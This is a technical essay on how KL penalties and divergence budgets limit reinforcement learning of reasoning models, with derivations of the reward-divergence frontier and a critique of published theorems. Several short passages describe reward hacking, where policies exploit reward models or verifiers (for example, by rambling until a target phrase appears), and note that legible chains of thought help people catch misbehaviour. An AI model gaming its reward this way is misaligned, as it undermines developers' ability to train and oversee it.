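# Limiting How Far Reinforcement Learning Moves a Reasoning Model, and What That Costs in Reward

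## The question and the concepts it needs

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Developers make one by training an existing language model further with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. This training moves the model away from where it started, and developers have often added a term to the score that keeps it close. Whether this restraint reduces performance depends on which restraint they choose and how they measure performance.

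### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, even if earlier training taught it to follow instructions. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The policy starts out identical to the base model.

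The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early and unusually full account of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the company sampled 16 outputs from the current policy, scored them, and compared each score with the average for that question. The update made the above-average outputs more probable and the others less so. Each step covered 32 questions, and the run that produced the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero lasted 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The outputs also grew much longer, and DeepSeek raised the cap on their length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 during the run.

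Most of the score came from a verifier, a program that gives an output 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with a known one; for code, it runs tests. The policy's expected reward, the average score of its outputs, is then its success rate. Where no program can check the answer, developers instead train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. Either score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want, and a policy can raise it in ways that do not achieve what they want, which is called reward hacking.

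Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy sometimes produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues showed this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) by rewarding models only for writing one particular film quotation. A model that already wrote it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Partial credit for near misses can help a model learn outputs it rarely produces, but a verifier that only marks answers right or wrong gives no partial credit.

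### Why developers have held models near the base model

The oldest reason for limiting how far reinforcement learning moves a model is to keep its text coherent. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Human raters judged only the style, so the reward did not require continuations to make sense or stay on topic. The researchers relied on a penalty on distance from the starting model for that.

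The same penalty guards against errors in the reward model. A reward model learns from a limited range of text and can be badly wrong outside it, so a policy that moves far enough may produce worthless outputs that score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason training from human preferences typically includes the penalty. The argument is weaker when rewards come from verifiers. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs, and Lambert argues in *Lecture 10* of a course on this kind of training that the penalty matters less now that so many rewards come from verifiers. The penalty still has some use, though, because policies can exploit verifiers too. Even with an exact-match check, Clay and colleagues had to add a length penalty to stop models from rambling until the target phrase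 appeared.

Developers also want the model to keep its other skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. How much it forgot tracked its KL divergence from the base model on the new task (the standard measure of drift, defined below). A simple curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a toy experiment with images. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting in these tests even without a penalty, because it tended to settle on solutions close to the base model.

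Later work suggests the link is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and lost skill, and some larger divergences came with less forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on five tasks in turn, and the usual penalty slowed the learning of new tasks without protecting the old ones. They attribute this to the penalty comparing the two models on prompts from the current task, while the forgetting happens on prompts from earlier tasks. The problem may be small for text alone. In *CFA* (2026), four text-only models lost less than one point on average across held-out benchmarks, and 7.2% on the worst single one. Those tasks were narrow, so the result may not hold for a long training run over many domains.

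Developers often start from a model that already refuses dangerous requests. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that further training can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. Staying close to the base model should preserve the refusals, along with the base model's faults. Training with a verifier does not always weaken refusals, however. In *CFA*, a small Qwen model refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both before and after reinforcement learning on school arithmetic.

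Reasoning models add a further worry, that training may make the chain of thought harder to understand. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward or penalise the text before it, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, describe a small model that merged the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it while working on an arithmetic problem. People who read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour need the words to keep their ordinary meanings.

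### Measuring the drift

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence in full) compares two probability distributions. For a given prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to output y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives to it. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Nobody can carry out the sum for a real language model, which has far too many possible outputs. In practice, as Lambert describes, developers sample outputs from the policy, compute their log-probabilities under both models,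 and subtract.

Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 50% of the time and the policy 90% of the time. If we count only two outcomes, right and wrong, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

That figure is a minimum, since it doesn't account for which right answers the policy gives. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses a toy base model with five outputs: three correct ones with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones at 0.25 each. Scaling up all three correct outputs in proportion to reach 90% success gives a divergence of exactly 0.37 nats. Putting the whole 90% on the first correct output, dropping the other two, and leaving 5% on each wrong one gives 1.82 nats. A verifier scores the two policies the same, so only the divergence distinguishes them. As Dymetman stresses, many quite different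 policies can share the highest reward, so a model's success rate is a poor measure of how far it has moved.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The formula above is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's outputs and grows when the policy produces outputs that the base model rarely would. The forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the base model's outputs and grows when the policy stops producing outputs that the base model would. In the two-outcome example, the forward KL is 0.51 nats and the reverse KL is 0.37. For the policy that drops two correct outputs altogether, the reverse KL is 1.82 nats and the forward KL is infinite.

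Training penalties nearly always use the reverse KL, but the forgetting results of Shenfeld and colleagues concern the forward KL. Sullivan and Koller also use a forward KL, but measure it from an idealised distribution of human language rather than from a base model. A theorem or experiment about one of these quantities doesn't support a claim about another without further argument.

### Per token and over the whole output

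The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence over a whole output is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) sets out. For outputs of a fixed length, the total divergence equals the length times the average divergence per token.

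With long chains of thought, the drift per token can be small while the total drift is large. A drift of 0.001 nats per token makes a typical token only about 0.1% more probable under the policy than under the base model. Over 30,000 tokens, this adds up to 30 nats, which makes a typical output about ten trillion times more probable under the policy. The per-token average also doesn't show where the change occurred. The 30 nats could come from a slight shift at every token, or from a shift of one nat at each of 30 decisive tokens with the rest unchanged.

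Older divergence figures also have to be read alongside output length. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats over 24-token cheerful continuations, or about 0.4 nats per token. The same 10 nats spread over 30,000 tokens would allow about 0.0003 nats per token, a limit more than a thousand times tighter.

The number 0.001 also appears in *DeepSeek-R1*, but there it is the weight on the penalty, which does not by itself measure how far the model moved. The weight's effect depends on whether developers apply the penalty to the whole output or to the average per token. With a weight of 0.001, a drift of 30 nats takes 0.03 off a reward of 1 in the first case and one millionth in the second. DeepSeek's researchers also point out that a penalty summed over tokens may discourage long outputs, which is a problem when longer reasoning helps make the model better.

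Developers measure divergence from a reference model. This is usually the base model, but some recipes, including DeepSeek's, replace it with a later checkpoint as training goes on. A model can therefore have a small divergence from a recent checkpoint and a large one from the base model. Here, unless stated otherwise, divergence means reverse KL from the base model over the whole output.

### Three demands, and the question

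People who say that a model should stay close to its base model may be asking for any of three things.

The strictest requirement is that the output distribution stay exactly the same. The divergence is then zero on every prompt, so the success rate cannot change. Anyone who asks for an improved model with an unchanged distribution must therefore mean "unchanged" in a looser sense.

A KL budget is looser. It sets a hard upper limit, ε, and the policy may move anywhere that keeps KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ ε. Movement within the limit is not penalized, even if it earns no reward.

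A KL penalty discourages the policy π from moving away from the reference policy π₀ but sets no limit on how far it can move. Training maximises the expected reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. The penalty applies to even small departures from π₀, so training favours a change only if it raises the expected reward by more than it raises the penalty.

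The penalty and the budget are closely related in theory. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard duality argument to show that the exact solutions of the penalised problem (the tilted distributions), taken over all values of β, trace out the highest reward available at each budget (the reward-divergence frontier). In practice, Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β by at most 2% per update, raising β when the policy had drifted too far and lowering it when the policy had not drifted far enough. This is closer to a budget, but the controller only steers the policy toward the target and does not forbid exceeding it.

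If a run with a penalty scores lower than a run without one, the penalty reduced reward at that strength. That result does not show that every fixed limit on how far the model moves would also reduce reward.

The question is which budgets ε satisfy R(ε) = R(∞), where R(ε) is the highest expected reward of any policy whose divergence from the base model is at most ε, and R(∞) is the highest expected reward with no limit. We consider one prompt at a time, because a budget averaged over many prompts can go mostly to the hard ones. A policy here is any probability distribution over outputs, whether or not a particular algorithm could find it. The reward is the score used in training. We leave aside for now whether that score reflects what the developers want and whether a given budget keeps the model safe.

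## Theory: the most reward a fixed divergence allows

For a single prompt, an exact formula gives the highest reward available at each KL budget. The derivation starts with a penalty on KL instead of a hard limit, because the penalised problem is easier to solve and its solutions also solve the problem with the limit.

### The best policy under a penalty

Write r(y) for the reward of output y. Training with a penalty maximises

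J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The first step is to move the reward inside the logarithm. Since r(y) is the same as β × ln[exp(r(y)/β)], the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / ( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their total Z. Dividing each term by Z gives a proper probability distribution, the tilted distribution:

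π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting it back into the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

Z depends only on the base model, the reward and β, so training can change only the second term. That term is zero when π equals π_β and negative for every other policy, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum. Dymetman points out that if a network cannot represent the tilted distribution exactly, the best representable policy under the penalty is the one with the smallest reverse KL from that distribution.

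Dymetman's toy model from the previous section illustrates the tilt. With β = 0.455, exp(1/β) is 9, so the tilt multiplies the probabilities of the correct outputs by 9 and leaves those of the wrong outputs unchanged. Dividing by the new total, 5, takes the three correct outputs from 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to 0.18, 0.396 and 0.324, and the two wrong ones from 0.25 to 0.05 each. The success rate rises from 50% to 90%, and the correct outputs keep their proportions to one another.

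The tilt applies to whole outputs, but a language model picks one token at a time. To sample from the tilted distribution, it would have to multiply each next-token probability by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations after that token, divided by the same average before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) computes such ratios by working backwards from the last token, for a simplified model whose next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Tokens that leave the average unchanged keep their base probabilities, so the divergence builds up at the tokens that affect the reward.

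### From the penalty to a hard budget

Suppose the tilted distribution for some β has divergence ε from the base model. Since it maximises J, every other policy π satisfies

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ E_β[r] − βε

where E_π[r] is the expected reward of π and E_β[r] that of the tilted distribution. Now take a policy that stays within a budget of ε. Its penalty is no larger than βε, so its expected reward cannot exceed E_β[r] without breaking the inequality. No policy within the budget beats the tilted distribution, and R(ε) is simply the tilted distribution's expected reward.

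As β falls from infinity towards zero, the tilted distribution moves steadily away from the base model, and its reward and divergence trace the whole frontier. The solution for a given hard budget is the tilted distribution whose β makes its divergence equal to the budget. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove this for a budget that grows in proportion to output length, which means a fixed average allowance per token.

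The same inequality implies that β is the slope of the frontier, which is the extra reward per nat that a small increase in divergence makes available. Since β falls as the divergence grows, each further nat adds less reward than the one before.

### How much reward the best policy gains

Monteiro Paes and colleagues turn the frontier into an exact formula for the gain in reward. Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilted distribution and rearranging gives

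r(y) = β ln[ π_β(y) / π₀(y) ] + β ln Z

for every output y. Averaging this over outputs from the tilted distribution gives β times the reverse KL, plus β ln Z. Averaging it over outputs from the base model gives minus β times the forward KL, plus the same β ln Z. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the constant:

gain = β × [ KL(π_β ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π_β) ]

In the toy example, the reverse KL of 0.368 nats and the forward KL of 0.511 nats add up to 0.879. Multiplying that sum by β = 0.455 gives the gain in success rate, 0.40. Because β shrinks as the two divergences grow, the gain does not grow in proportion to them.

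One drawback is that the formula involves the tilted distribution, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the base model:

gain = Cov( r, exp(r/β) / Z )

The second quantity is the factor by which the tilt changes each output's probability. If all of the base model's outputs receive the same reward, the covariance is zero and no amount of divergence increases the average reward. If a few outputs score far above the rest, a small β gives them large weights, and the average reward rises a lot.

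Anyone who can sample from the base model and score the samples can estimate this covariance and the divergence at the same β, and so plot the frontier without training anything. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests on summarisation and on safe answers to harmful prompts, the estimates usually converged with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. They converged more slowly at small β, where a few high-scoring samples carry most of the weight. This matters for difficult problems with a verifier. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 samples will contain no correct answer about 90% of the time, and the estimated gain will then be zero at every β.

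### The square-root bound and when it is tight

Earlier theory gave only an upper bound. Several groups had noticed in experiments that reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that this pattern is a ceiling:

gain ≤ √( 2σ² × KL(π ‖ π₀) )

The proof assumes that the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme rewards are at least as rare as under a bell curve with variance σ². Under that assumption, no algorithm can exceed the ceiling. If the base model produces high rewards more often than under a bell curve, the ceiling is higher. For one such class of distributions, Mroueh adds a term to the ceiling that is proportional to the divergence itself.

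The bound is exact when the base model's rewards follow a bell curve. Tilting shifts the curve up by σ²/β without changing its width, and the divergence is σ²/(2β²). Substituting this divergence into the bound gives σ²/β, which equals the actual gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recover this case from their formula, since the forward and reverse KL are equal here.

Rewards from a verifier are far from normally distributed. For rewards between zero and a maximum R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of R × √(KL/2) on the gain in reward, which needs no assumption about the tails of the distribution. With a verifier, R is 1. In the toy example, where the base model succeeds half the time, the bound at 0.37 nats is 0.43 and the largest possible gain is 0.40, so the bound is nearly tight.

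The bound is much looser on hard problems. A success rate cannot rise by more than 1, and the bound permits a rise of 1 at 2 nats, so it rules out nothing beyond that point. The divergence needed to master a problem depends on how often the base model already succeeds. The bound leaves this out, so someone relying on it might wrongly conclude that 2 nats are enough for any problem.

### The minimum cost of a higher success rate

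With a verifier, let p be the base model's success rate on a prompt and q the policy's. The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem which states that grouping outcomes together never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. Grouping all outputs into right and wrong turns each model into a biased coin, so the divergence over full outputs is at least the divergence between the coins:

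KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ]

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this inequality to criticise the common practice of sampling many answers to a hard problem and training on the rare correct one. If the model succeeds about once in N attempts, raising its success rate to q requires a divergence of roughly q ln N nats, less a correction of at most 0.69. Reaching 90% requires at least 2.2 nats for a problem the model solves once in 16 attempts, against 0.37 for one it solves half the time. A single success in 16 samples gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate, but the required divergence grows logarithmically with difficulty however that rate is estimated.

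The divergence over full outputs is exactly the sum of the coin-flip divergence, q times the divergence among the correct outputs, and 1 − q times the divergence among the wrong ones. The last two terms measure how far the policy has changed the relative probabilities of outputs that earn the same reward. They are zero when the policy keeps the base model's proportions within each group.

This explains why the two 90% policies in the previous section have different divergences, 0.37 and 1.82 nats. The second policy's correct outputs all give an answer that made up only a fifth of the base model's correct outputs, which adds 0.9 × ln 5, or 1.45 nats, without adding any reward. The tilted distribution avoids this extra divergence because exp(r/β) is the same for all correct outputs and the same for all wrong ones. It therefore meets the coin-flip bound exactly, so the bound gives the highest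 reward achievable at each divergence.

### What β does to the success rate

For a right-or-wrong reward, the tilt multiplies the weight of every correct output by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones unchanged. The odds of success, q/(1 − q), are therefore exp(1/β) times the base model's odds. In logarithms,

ln[ q/(1 − q) ] = ln[ p/(1 − p) ] + 1/β

The penalty weight β adds 1/β to the log-odds of success on every prompt, so the same β leads to quite different success rates on different prompts. At β = 0.1 the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which takes a prompt from 1% to 99.5% but a prompt at 0.01% only to 69%. Dymetman calculates that a 90% target requires β = 0.45 if the base model succeeds half the time, and β = 0.23 if it succeeds a tenth of the time. He suggests that developers choose the target success rate and work out β from it, which requires an estimate of p, the base model's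 success rate.

At any β above zero, the tilted distribution still gives some wrong answers, so a penalty always lowers the reward at the optimum, although the loss can be tiny. If DeepSeek's weight of 0.001 applied to the whole output, the optimum would multiply the odds of success by e¹⁰⁰⁰ and would be indistinguishable from full success on any prompt of practical interest. When a run with such a small weight scores lower than a run without a penalty, the cause must be the course of training or what the network can represent, because the optimal rewards are nearly identical.

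The calculation also assumes that the penalty is always measured against the same base model. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies repeated updates, whose steps in log-odds are each scaled by 1/β and add up. Here β controls how fast the model changes, and the total change depends on the number of updates. The success rate q changes at a rate proportional to q(1 − q), so with equal weight on every prompt, progress is slow on problems the model almost never solves.

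### The cost of full success

The always-correct policy closest to the base model in KL divergence is the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on being correct. It gives each correct output its base probability divided by p, the base model's probability of being correct, and gives wrong outputs zero probability. One could sample from it by running the base model until an answer passes the verifier, then keeping that answer.

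Dymetman's proof that this is the closest policy takes a few lines. For a correct output y, the base probability π₀(y) equals p times the filtered model's probability. Substituting this into the divergence of any always-correct policy π gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ filtered model) + ln(1/p)

The second term is the same for every always-correct policy, and the first is zero only for the filtered model. An always-correct policy therefore has a divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats, and only the filtered model attains this minimum. As β goes to zero, the tilted distributions approach the filtered model, and their divergences approach ln(1/p) from below.

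The table applies the coin-flip formula to four levels of difficulty, with divergences in nats.

| Base success rate | Divergence needed for 90% success | Divergence needed for full success | Best success rate with a budget of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 86% |
| 1% | 3.8 | 4.6 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 8.0 | 9.2 | 16% |

For the prompt that the base model solves 1% of the time, a budget of 1 nat caps the success rate near 36%. At q = 0.357, the coin-flip divergence is 0.357 × ln(0.357/0.01) + 0.643 × ln(0.643/0.99), or about 1.28 − 0.28 = 1.00. The log-odds rise by 4, from −4.6 to −0.6, so the matching penalty weight is about 0.25.

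The first nat raises this prompt's success rate by 35 percentage points, by far the largest gain from any nat, and the remaining 64 points take another 3.6 nats. On the hardest prompt in the table, one nat multiplies the success rate by more than 1,500, but the policy is still wrong five times out of six. A tight budget can thus allow a large relative improvement and still prevent the policy from gaining most of the reward that training could have earned.

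The required divergence grows only with the logarithm of difficulty. A problem that is a hundred times harder needs 4.6 more nats, whether the base success rate falls from 1% to 0.01% or from 0.01% to 0.0001%. Output length affects the requirement only through p. Over a chain of thought of 30,000 tokens, the 9.2 nats needed at a base success rate of 0.01% come to about 0.0003 nats per token. Over the same length, the 30 nats in the previous section's example would be enough to reach full success on a problem that the base model solves once in ten trillion attempts, provided the policy used all of them on the right tokens.

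### One budget for easy and hard prompts

The analysis so far gives each prompt its own budget. Developers more often set one β for all prompts, or track one divergence averaged over them. Mroueh defines the budget as this average. The best policy then tilts the response distribution for every prompt with the same β, chosen so that the average divergence equals the limit. With a verifier, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by the same amount on every prompt, however hard it is.

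The resulting divergence varies greatly between prompts. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the forward KL is zero on prompts the base model always or never solves, and largest on prompts in between. The reverse KL behaves similarly. At β = 0.25, it peaks at about 1.7 nats, on prompts the base model solves about 6% of the time.

Consider two prompts with base success rates of 50% and 1%, and an average budget of 1 nat per prompt. A separate limit of 1 nat on each would allow 100% success on the first and 36% on the second, an average of 68%. If the prompts share the budget, the best β is about 0.23. The easier prompt then reaches 99% success with 0.6 nats and the harder one reaches 45% with 1.4, which raises the average to 72%. Sharing helps because the divergence left over from the easier prompt can go to the harder one, but the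 model then moves further on the harder prompt than the nominal limit of 1 nat.

A divergence budget shared across prompts allows full reward if it is at least the average of ln(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate on each prompt. If the base model solves nine prompts 90% of the time and a tenth 0.01% of the time, full success on all ten requires an average divergence of only 1.02 nats, but a divergence of 9.2 nats on the tenth. An average of about 1 nat therefore gives little information about how far the policy has moved on any particular prompt.

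A shared β can also leave success rates on hard prompts near zero. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy succeeds only 0.5% of the time on a prompt where the base model succeeds 0.01% of the time. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the reward. Going from near zero to 10% on a hard problem earns as much as going from 90% to 100% on an easy one, but the second change needs much less divergence.

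Their remedy is to reward the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that the best policy for this objective is still a tilted distribution, but with an effective penalty weight that varies by prompt:

β_eff = β / [ k (1 − q)^(k−1) ]

Here q is the best policy's success rate, which the researchers find by solving one equation per prompt. With k = 4 and β = 0.25, the optimal success rate rises from 0.5% to 21% for the prompt that starts at 0.01%. For a prompt that starts at 50%, it falls from 98% to 66%, because a model that succeeds two times in three will almost certainly succeed at least once in four attempts. The same β can therefore limit improvement on easy prompts or hard ones, depending on which measure of success the developers train for.

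### When a budget costs nothing

For one prompt and a right-or-wrong reward, the condition R(ε) = R(∞) now has an exact answer. If the base model sometimes succeeds, the highest success rate without a limit is 100%, and a budget costs nothing if and only if

ε ≥ ln(1/p)

No training algorithm can achieve full reward with a divergence budget below that value. At exactly that value, only the filtered model achieves it. With a larger budget, many policies do, including some that no longer produce most of the base model's correct answers. The budget and the reward provide no basis for choosing among these policies.

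Matrenok and colleagues note that if p is exactly zero, every policy with finite divergence also has a success rate of zero, because giving any probability to an output that the base model never produces makes the divergence infinite. Without a limit on divergence, a policy could succeed every time by putting all its probability on a correct answer.

Standard language models give every token some probability, so p is rarely exactly zero, but it can be very small. If every correct answer required 100 particular tokens that the base model gives a probability of 10% each, full success would take a divergence of 230 nats. A budget that large would hardly limit the policy on that prompt.

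The same rule holds for rewards with more than two levels. When some outputs earn the highest possible reward, Dymetman shows that reaching that maximum requires a divergence of ln(1/P), where P is the base model's total probability of producing one of those outputs. With a verifier, all correct answers share the top score, so P can be fairly large. A reward model usually gives slightly different scores to different texts, so the top score may belong to a single long output with a tiny probability. In the bell-curve case, the reward has no maximum, and more divergence always makes more reward available. It is therefore realistic to set a hard divergence budget without losing reward mainly when many outputs can earn the full reward.

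These results describe the best possible distribution over outputs, which a trained network may not reach. No algorithm can reach full success with a divergence below ln(1/p), but a higher limit guarantees only that a policy with full success exists within it. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, such as PPO and GRPO, can use the same divergence and get less reward than the best distribution.

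## Theory: the impossibility theorems and what they assume

In principle, a KL budget of at least ln(1/p) need not reduce reward, because the filtered model fits within it. Some recent theorems seem to imply tighter limits. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that reinforcement learning and supervised training inevitably damage each other's results. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* that reinforcement learning can need infeasibly many samples on prompts the base model almost never solves.

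One half of the conflict that Niu and colleagues describe is nearly true by definition, and the other half depends on a condition that does not hold for verifiers. The barrier that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe is real, but it concerns how hard it is to find a good policy, which their analysis assumes exists.

### The claim that training stages conflict

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability π(y) that it gives to each example y. The supervised loss is the average of −ln π(y) over the examples. Developers often alternate supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did twice in making DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model for the next round of reinforcement learning, so any damage to what the model learned in the supervised stage would come from moving away from the reference.

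Niu and colleagues treat the two orders separately because any longer sequence of stages is a chain of them. They assume that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution and that the reward is bounded.

### Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

For this order, Niu and colleagues assume that fine-tuning has succeeded perfectly, so that the model's distribution π₀ is exactly the distribution of the example answers. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then leads to the tilted distribution. Taking minus the logarithm of its formula gives

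−ln π_β(y) = −ln π₀(y) − r(y)/β + ln Z

The next step is to average over the example answers. The left side becomes the new supervised loss, and the first term on the right becomes the old one. The loss has therefore changed by

C = ln Z − E₀[r]/β

where E₀[r] is the average reward of the example answers. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over those same answers. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so ln Z is at least E₀[r]/β and C cannot be negative.

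C is the forward KL divergence from the fitted distribution to the new policy, KL(π₀ ‖ π_β). Any change to a model that fits its examples perfectly, whether or not it comes from reinforcement learning, raises the supervised loss by the forward KL, because a perfect fit minimizes that loss.

The increase is strictly positive only if the reward varies among the outputs that the fine-tuned model produces. With a verifier, this means some of the example answers must be wrong. If they are all correct, a model that fits them perfectly already succeeds every time, the tilt changes nothing, and C is zero. The extra loss in the theorem therefore comes from the policy no longer imitating the mistakes in its examples, which is what the developers wanted. By contrast, a reward model can score one good answer above another, and the policy then gives up some acceptable answers too.

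Reinforcement learning can lower the supervised loss even after a supervised stage that reached a low loss, although Niu and colleagues also describe the result more loosely, as if the loss had to rise in every such case. Suppose every example answer is correct, and the fine-tuned model gives correct answers 80% of the time, in the same proportions as the examples. Its loss is then ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, above the minimum. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 99% and keeps the proportions, the gap shrinks to 0.01 nats.

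The theorem is of little help in determining how much a limit on divergence reduces reward. It does not show that a gain in reward requires a large divergence, or that limiting divergence would reduce the gain.

### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

The more ambitious claim, about the opposite order, is that later supervised training must lower the reward that reinforcement learning achieved. Niu and colleagues first prove a weaker result. If rewards lie between −R and R, and the supervised stage moves the policy by an average divergence of at most B, the expected reward can rise by at most R × √(2B). The inequality in their proof limits losses by the same amount, although they present the result as a limit on improvement. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a divergence of 0.02 nats, the average reward can change by at most 0.2, which is 10 percentage points of success. A tight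 KL limit on the supervised stage would therefore protect the earlier gains.

To prove that the reward must fall, Niu and colleagues assume that the divergence of the fine-tuned policy from the policy before it, π_RL, lies between two positive numbers, a and A. Their proof then introduces a growth condition. For some positive number λ, every policy π within a divergence of A is supposed to satisfy

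E_π[r] ≤ E_RL[r] − λ × KL(π ‖ π_RL)

where E_RL[r] is the expected reward of π_RL. The fine-tuned policy is at least a nats away, so its reward must be lower by at least λa.

The proof relies almost entirely on the growth condition, which already implies that every departure from π_RL lowers the reward. Niu and colleagues mention in passing that they assume this kind of curvature, but their formal assumption only bounds the divergence. The proof wrongly presents the growth condition as a consequence of that bound.

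The theorem as stated is false, because it can fail when the verifier accepts more than one answer. Suppose the prompt asks for a number whose square is 9, and the policy after reinforcement learning answers 3 half the time and −3 half the time. Fine-tuning on examples where the answer is mostly 3 changes these shares to 80% and 20%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19 nats, which meets the formal assumption with a = 0.1 and A = 1. However, the success rate is 100% both before and after fine-tuning.

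Such cases are the norm for reasoning models. Even when a problem has a single final answer, the verifier accepts every chain of thought that ends in it, and each wording is a separate output. Many distributions therefore share the top reward, as in Dymetman's toy model, so supervised training can move a policy far without changing its score.

A more general argument leads to the same conclusion. If a policy's expected reward is exactly the maximum possible, every output it can produce earns the top score. Any other policy with a finite reverse KL from it can produce only those outputs, so moving to that policy loses no reward.

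Niu and colleagues train with a KL penalty, and the optimum under a penalty still gives some wrong answers, so they do not start from such a maximum. On the earlier prompt with a base success rate of 1%, the tilted distribution at β = 0.25 succeeds about 36% of the time. Fine-tuning on correct answers could then raise the success rate to 60% with a divergence of only 0.12 nats from the tilted distribution. This supervised stage would increase the reward by 24 percentage points, but the theorem requires it to decrease the reward.

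The growth condition could still hold for a network that cannot represent every distribution, such as one that can improve on some prompts only by getting worse on others. Anyone relying on the theorem would have to show that the condition holds for their network. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes" (2026)* gives a case where no conflict arises. It proves that, for a shallow model and a single training step, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both reach high accuracy on problems the training data cover.

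### The experiment on grammatical judgements

Niu and colleagues tested their claims on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They used CoLA, a collection of 10,657 English sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. During reinforcement learning, the model had to judge whether each sentence was grammatical, and it received a reward of +1 for the right label and −1 otherwise.

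When the researchers fine-tuned the model for two passes over the data and then applied reinforcement learning, the supervised loss on test sentences jumped immediately and eventually exceeded that of the original model. When they applied reinforcement learning first, the reward dropped sharply once fine-tuning began. The average reward was about 0.385 for the original model and 0.343 for the final one, or roughly 69% and 67% accuracy. The researchers calculated these figures by looking for the label anywhere in the output, because the fine-tuned model sometimes used a format that the stricter training reward would have counted as wrong.

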